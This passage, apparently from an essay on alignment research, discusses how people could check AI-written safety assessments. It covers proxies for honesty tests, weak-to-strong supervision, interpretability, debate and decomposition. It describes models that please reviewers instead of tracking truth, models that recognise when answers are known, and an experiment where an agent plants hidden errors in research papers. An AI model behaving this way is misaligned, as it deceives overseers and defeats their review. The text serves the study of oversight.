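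Bowkis and colleagues raise a similar problem for proxies. Developers might train an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping that it will learn to design better ones. But if those tests measure honesty badly, the agent may learn only to predict their results. They also doubt that the quality of AI writing is evidence that training on tasks with checkable answers will carry over to safety judgements. People are good at judging writing, so developers could train models on it directly.

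A test can distinguish a model that follows the truth from one that follows its reviewers' opinions if the reviewers are sometimes wrong and somebody else knows the right answers. For instance, non-experts could supervise a model on work that experts can judge, and the experts could then check which kind of model it was. Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment had roughly this design, with a small model as the supervisor, and its methods carried over to mathematics much better than to code. The fixes in Anthropic's second experiment carried over more widely, though only for failures that researchers could already measure.

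Developers could repeat such tests in many subjects, with larger and larger gaps between the supervisors and the experts. A pattern that held throughout would be good evidence about the next larger gap, but weaker evidence about work that no expert can judge, especially if the model can recognise when somebody knows the answers.

Developers can also study how a model arrives at its work. Carlsmith compares this to a police investigator believing a suspect's alibi partly because few people could invent such a detailed and consistent story. The same alibi from a superintelligence would prove very little. If interpretability tools showed that a model was trying to give true answers, developers could distinguish it from one trying to please its reviewers. But its answers could still be false, a possibility that the boss in Wentworth's example overlooked.

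### Dividing a judgement into parts

Another approach is to decompose a hard judgement into easier ones. In a debate between two AI systems, for example, each attacks the weakest step in the other's argument, and a person may have to judge only that step. Decomposition worked very well for the formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, where Lean checked how the parts fitted together.

When a safety assessment is divided into parts, the parts often require judgement too. For example, experts may disagree about how relevant an experiment on a deliberately flawed model is to a new and more capable one. Bowkis and colleagues accept that decomposition is still useful if people can judge each part more reliably than the whole, but they regard how far this is true of alignment research as an open question. Carlsmith expects it to be hard to evaluate a paper one paragraph at a time, and mentions a 2020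 experiment by the research organisation Ought in which dividing up coding tasks was less efficient than giving them to one person. That experiment is old and tested human workers, so it is weak evidence about what AI systems can do now.

Combining the parts is a separate difficulty. Reviewers could correctly judge that each of the ten studies in the example favours safety by 3 to 1, then multiply the results to get 59,049 to 1, a total that is wrong by a factor of almost 6,000. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that existing methods of this kind are not suitable for evaluating safety assessments because they don't adequately handle connections between the parts.

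Debate could be an exception in favourable cases. A system arguing that the model is unsafe would have a strong incentive to point out that all ten studies rely on the same assumption, and a person could understand that objection without reading any of the studies in full. The person would still have to estimate how likely the assumption is to be false. And if both debaters were copies of the same model, both might miss the objection.

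Bowkis and colleagues propose experiments to measure some of these risks. Researchers could score agents on forecasts of events that depend on one another, to test whether the agents combine correlated evidence correctly. In another experiment, one team would have an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers, and a second team would look for them with the help of other agents. The share of errors they missed would directly measure how much gets past review. But somebody has to think of an error to plant it, so the experiment would reveal least about the assumptions that both teams take for granted.
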